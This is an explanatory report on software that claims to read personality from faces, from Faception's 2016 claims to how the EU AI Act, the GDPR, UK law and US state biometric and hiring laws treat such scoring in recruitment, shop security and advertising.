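Faception said its software could recognize extraverts, geniuses, great poker players, white-collar criminals, pedophiles and terrorists. Techdirt's *Israeli Company Claims Its Software Can Look At Your Face* (2016) quotes Faception's chief executive, Shai Gilboa, as saying that personality is "determined by our DNA and reflected in our face." Of the categories Faception listed, only extraversion is a Big Five trait. The others are abilities, or crimes that people with very different personalities commit.

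According to Security Today's *Face Recognition Start-up Says It Can Identify Terrorists* (2016), the company had built 15 classifiers and could apply them to live video, recordings or databases of pictures. Andrews and colleagues, in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, report that the company also offered to predict "bingo playing" in its marketing to defense contractors.

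The only test described in these 2016 reports involved poker players. Boing Boing (2016), quoting The Washington Post, reports that Faception compared photographs of 50 amateur players with a database of professionals and picked four as the likely best. Two of the four were among the three finalists. Four players chosen at random would include at least two finalists only about 1.4% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation if the account is accurate.

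The tournament result has other possible explanations. The account came from Gilboa, and a start-up that shared investors with Faception organized the tournament. Faception could also choose which results to tell a journalist about. The software may have responded to age, sex or sunglasses, any of which could indicate who plays a lot of poker. Success at the tournament is no evidence that the software can find terrorists. Testing that would require photographs of many terrorists, taken under the same conditions as photographs of everyone else.

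Popular Science reports that Faception claimed to have signed a $750,000 contract with "a homeland security agency". Computerworld's *Faception can allegedly tell if you're a terrorist* (2016) doesn't name the agency either. The public evidence of a sale is therefore the company's own claim. The reports don't describe the software in operation, cite an independent test or identify anyone whom an agency stopped because of a score. Security agencies rarely discuss their purchases, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody used the software.

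Use in hiring is much better documented because HireVue's customers screened applicants with its software and outside auditors examined it. The company later dropped facial analysis. Use in advertising is less well documented. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a Motherboard report that the company Mattersight would begin building personality profiles from faces on YouTube and Vine, but the report describes only a plan.

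### The European Union's bans

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. It has no category for physiognomy and no general ban on scoring personality from a face, so a company has to check each use against several bans. The main guide to these bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority.

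The ban on crime prediction comes closest to Faception's product. It covers software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Commission interprets "traits and characteristics" much more broadly than psychologists do, citing examples such as nationality, debts and type of car. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who predict riots or terrorism solely from biometric data such as facial features. A police force that relied on a face score alone would therefore break the law.

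The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a suspect's attempt to buy weapons. The Commission says any other information has to be real, substantial and meaningful, so police couldn't escape the ban by adding a token detail to a face score. The gap is larger for security agencies, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An agency like the one Faception described might be able to rely on that exclusion.

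Another ban covers software that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company could not sell a detector of sexual orientation based on Wang and Kosinski's method, however accurate it was. The list does not include personality traits.

The ban on social scoring does mention personality. It concerns AI that classifies people over a period of time by their social behavior or their personal or personality characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the original data. A landlord who followed applicants' holiday pictures for months, scored their conscientiousness, and turned away those with low scores would come much closer to violating the ban than a shop that scanned a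 face once at its entrance.

### Is a personality score emotion recognition?

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban also covers emotion recognition used on job applicants.

The definition of emotion recognition covers software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, including faces, voices and movements. The Commission lists emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt, and says that the concept should be read broadly. It also warns companies not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". It does not mention personality traits here. Lawmakers used the word "personality" in the bans on social scoring and crime prediction, so they could have included it in this definition too. The better reading is that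 a score for a lasting trait is not, by itself, emotion recognition.

Some personality products may still be forbidden because they infer emotions along the way. *EMMR*, for example, uses emotion as a step toward personality scores, so an employer in the EU could not lawfully use such a system on candidates. The system that won the 2017 ChaLearn competition is a harder case, because it used a network trained on photographs labeled with emotions, but its final output was trait scores. The Commission notes in a footnote that the technology's capability to infer emotions also counts when a company puts a product on the market, so such a design would be risky to sell to recruiters.

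The Commission does not treat counting smiles as emotion recognition, and gives the example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its newsreaders smile. A program that calculated an extraversion score directly from smile counts would therefore probably fall outside the ban. Neuroticism is harder to separate from emotion because it covers anxiety. A vendor that uses a two-minute recording to infer that a candidate is generally anxious, which is a trait, may find it hard to show that its software doesn't also infer that the candidate seems anxious in the recording, which is an emotion.

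Software that reads only a transcript is outside this ban, because words alone are not biometric data.

### Recruitment software from December 2027

AI that evaluates job candidates belongs to the Act's high-risk class, which is legal but subject to extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "evaluate" broadly. One example is software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for interview, and a footnote mentions systems that process video. A system is still high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision, if its score appreciably influences that decision. A vendor can't use the exemption for minor tasks if its software profiles people, and scoring personality is profiling.

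These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review notes that the delay also covers systems for law enforcement and education. The Commission's interpretation is still a draft. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

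The 2026 regulation also largely exempts existing products. Systems on the market or in use before December 2027 come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, although companies supplying public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could start selling a face-scoring product in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it didn't change the design significantly.

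For products that do come under these rules, the duties include risk management, human oversight and suitable training data. Developers also have to examine their assumptions about what their data measure, which is close to asking about construct validity. A developer that trained software on the First Impressions labels would have trouble explaining why strangers' impressions should count as measurements of conscientiousness.

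### Data protection in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to face scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. An identifiable person's picture and any score attached to it are personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for using them. It must also tell people how it uses the data, collect no more than its purpose requires, and keep the data accurate. The accuracy requirement is difficult to meet if the company presents a prediction as a fact about someone when it correlates with questionnaire scores at 0.24.

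The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as automatically rejecting a job applicant. An employer normally needs a specific legal ground for such a decision and must let the applicant contest it before a human.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. The Commission notes that the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, because it doesn't require that the data allow identification. Face scoring may still sometimes come under the stricter GDPR rules. Kachur's system, for example, starts with a network trained to tell faces apart. A company that kept the numbers this network produces for each face could use them to identify people, even if it wanted only a personality score.

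The UK kept most of these rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2025 Parliament loosened the restrictions on automated decisions but kept tighter limits for sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organizations in 2022 against technology that analyzes emotions, saying that it was immature and might never work. Its audits of AI recruitment tools, published in 2024, found that some inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Neither the warning nor the audits ban personality scoring, but a company that ignored them would find it harder to claim that it had considered the risks.

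### The United States

The US has no federal law specifically about reading personality from faces. Ordinary discrimination law applies to employers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In their slides, Guenzel and colleagues list four state and city laws on AI in hiring, from Illinois, Maryland, New York City and Colorado.

Illinois regulates face scoring most directly. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act requires employers that use AI to analyze recorded interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the software works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. They also have to delete a recording within 30 days if the applicant asks. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has also barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

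Maryland employers must get a job applicant's signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of the applicant's face during an interview. The law defines facial recognition as technology used to recognize or track people, so software that only scores personality may fall outside it.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. Employers must notify candidates and have had the tool independently audited for bias within the previous year. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Software that gave every candidate a random score would probably pass, because the audit doesn't test whether the scores are valid.

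Colorado's 2024 law is broader. As passed, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including hiring, and gave people a way to appeal. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so an employer should check the current text.

Lawsuits over biometric privacy have been a bigger threat to companies than most of these hiring rules. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment limits each person to a single award for repeated scans. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants accused the company of scanning their faces in video interviews without proper consent, and in 2024 a federal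 judge in Illinois let most of the case go ahead.

Courts have not settled whether the Illinois law covers scans that can't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law covers a face scan only if it can identify a person. The ruling helps vendors whose software measures only expressions, but much less if that software starts with a face-recognition network.

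Massachusetts has an older law that bars employers from using lie detectors on applicants. It covers any device that gives an opinion about someone's honesty, not only traditional polygraphs. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant argued that a HireVue video interview, with software that analyzed facial expressions, was such a test. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding the argument plausible without deciding whether the software was a lie detector. The law would be hard to use against an extraversion score, but much easier to use against a video score for honesty-humility, the trait that the HEXACO questionnaire adds to the Big Five.

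### One face score, three uses

Suppose a company sells a program that scores the Big Five from a camera image but doesn't infer emotions or identify anyone. A recruiter runs it on video interviews, a shop uses it to decide which customers guards should follow, and an advertiser uses it to show party holidays to extraverts and quiet cottages to everyone else. The table gives the likely position under each legal system.

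| Place | Recruitment | Shop security | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal with GDPR safeguards; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Possibly banned as crime prediction; hard to justify under the GDPR | Legal with notice and a GDPR basis |
| UK | Legal with data protection safeguards | Hard to justify under data protection law | Legal with notice and a legal basis |
| Illinois | Needs notice, explanation and consent | Needs written consent if the scan counts as biometric | Needs written consent if the scan counts as biometric |
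| Most other US states | Legal unless it discriminates | Mostly legal, but the Federal Trade Commission can intervene | Mostly legal |

Shop security is the hardest use to classify in the EU. The Commission says the crime-prediction ban doesn't cover private companies that assess customers to protect their own business, provided any connection with crime is "accidental and secondary". The connection is hardly accidental when a shop follows people because software suggests they will steal, since the software is predicting a particular crime. But the Commission also says the emotion-recognition ban doesn't stop a supermarket or bank from using cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, if there are sufficient safeguards. That example concerns how someone is behaving at the time, so it doesn't settle whether a shop may treat a calm customer as a likely thief because of their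 face.

The closest US precedent involves identifying people by their faces. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after alleging that false matches had led staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. A shop using personality scores could face a similar complaint and would have a weaker defense, because a face match can at least be checked against the person's identity.

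The European Commission says the EU's emotion-recognition ban doesn't cover billboards that react to customers' emotions, but it classes them as high-risk. A billboard that guesses whether a passerby is neurotic would probably avoid that class, because personality is neither an emotion nor one of the sensitive characteristics in the high-risk rules. The advertiser would still have to tell people that the system was sorting them by their faces. The EU would ban the billboard if it guessed people's political views from their faces.
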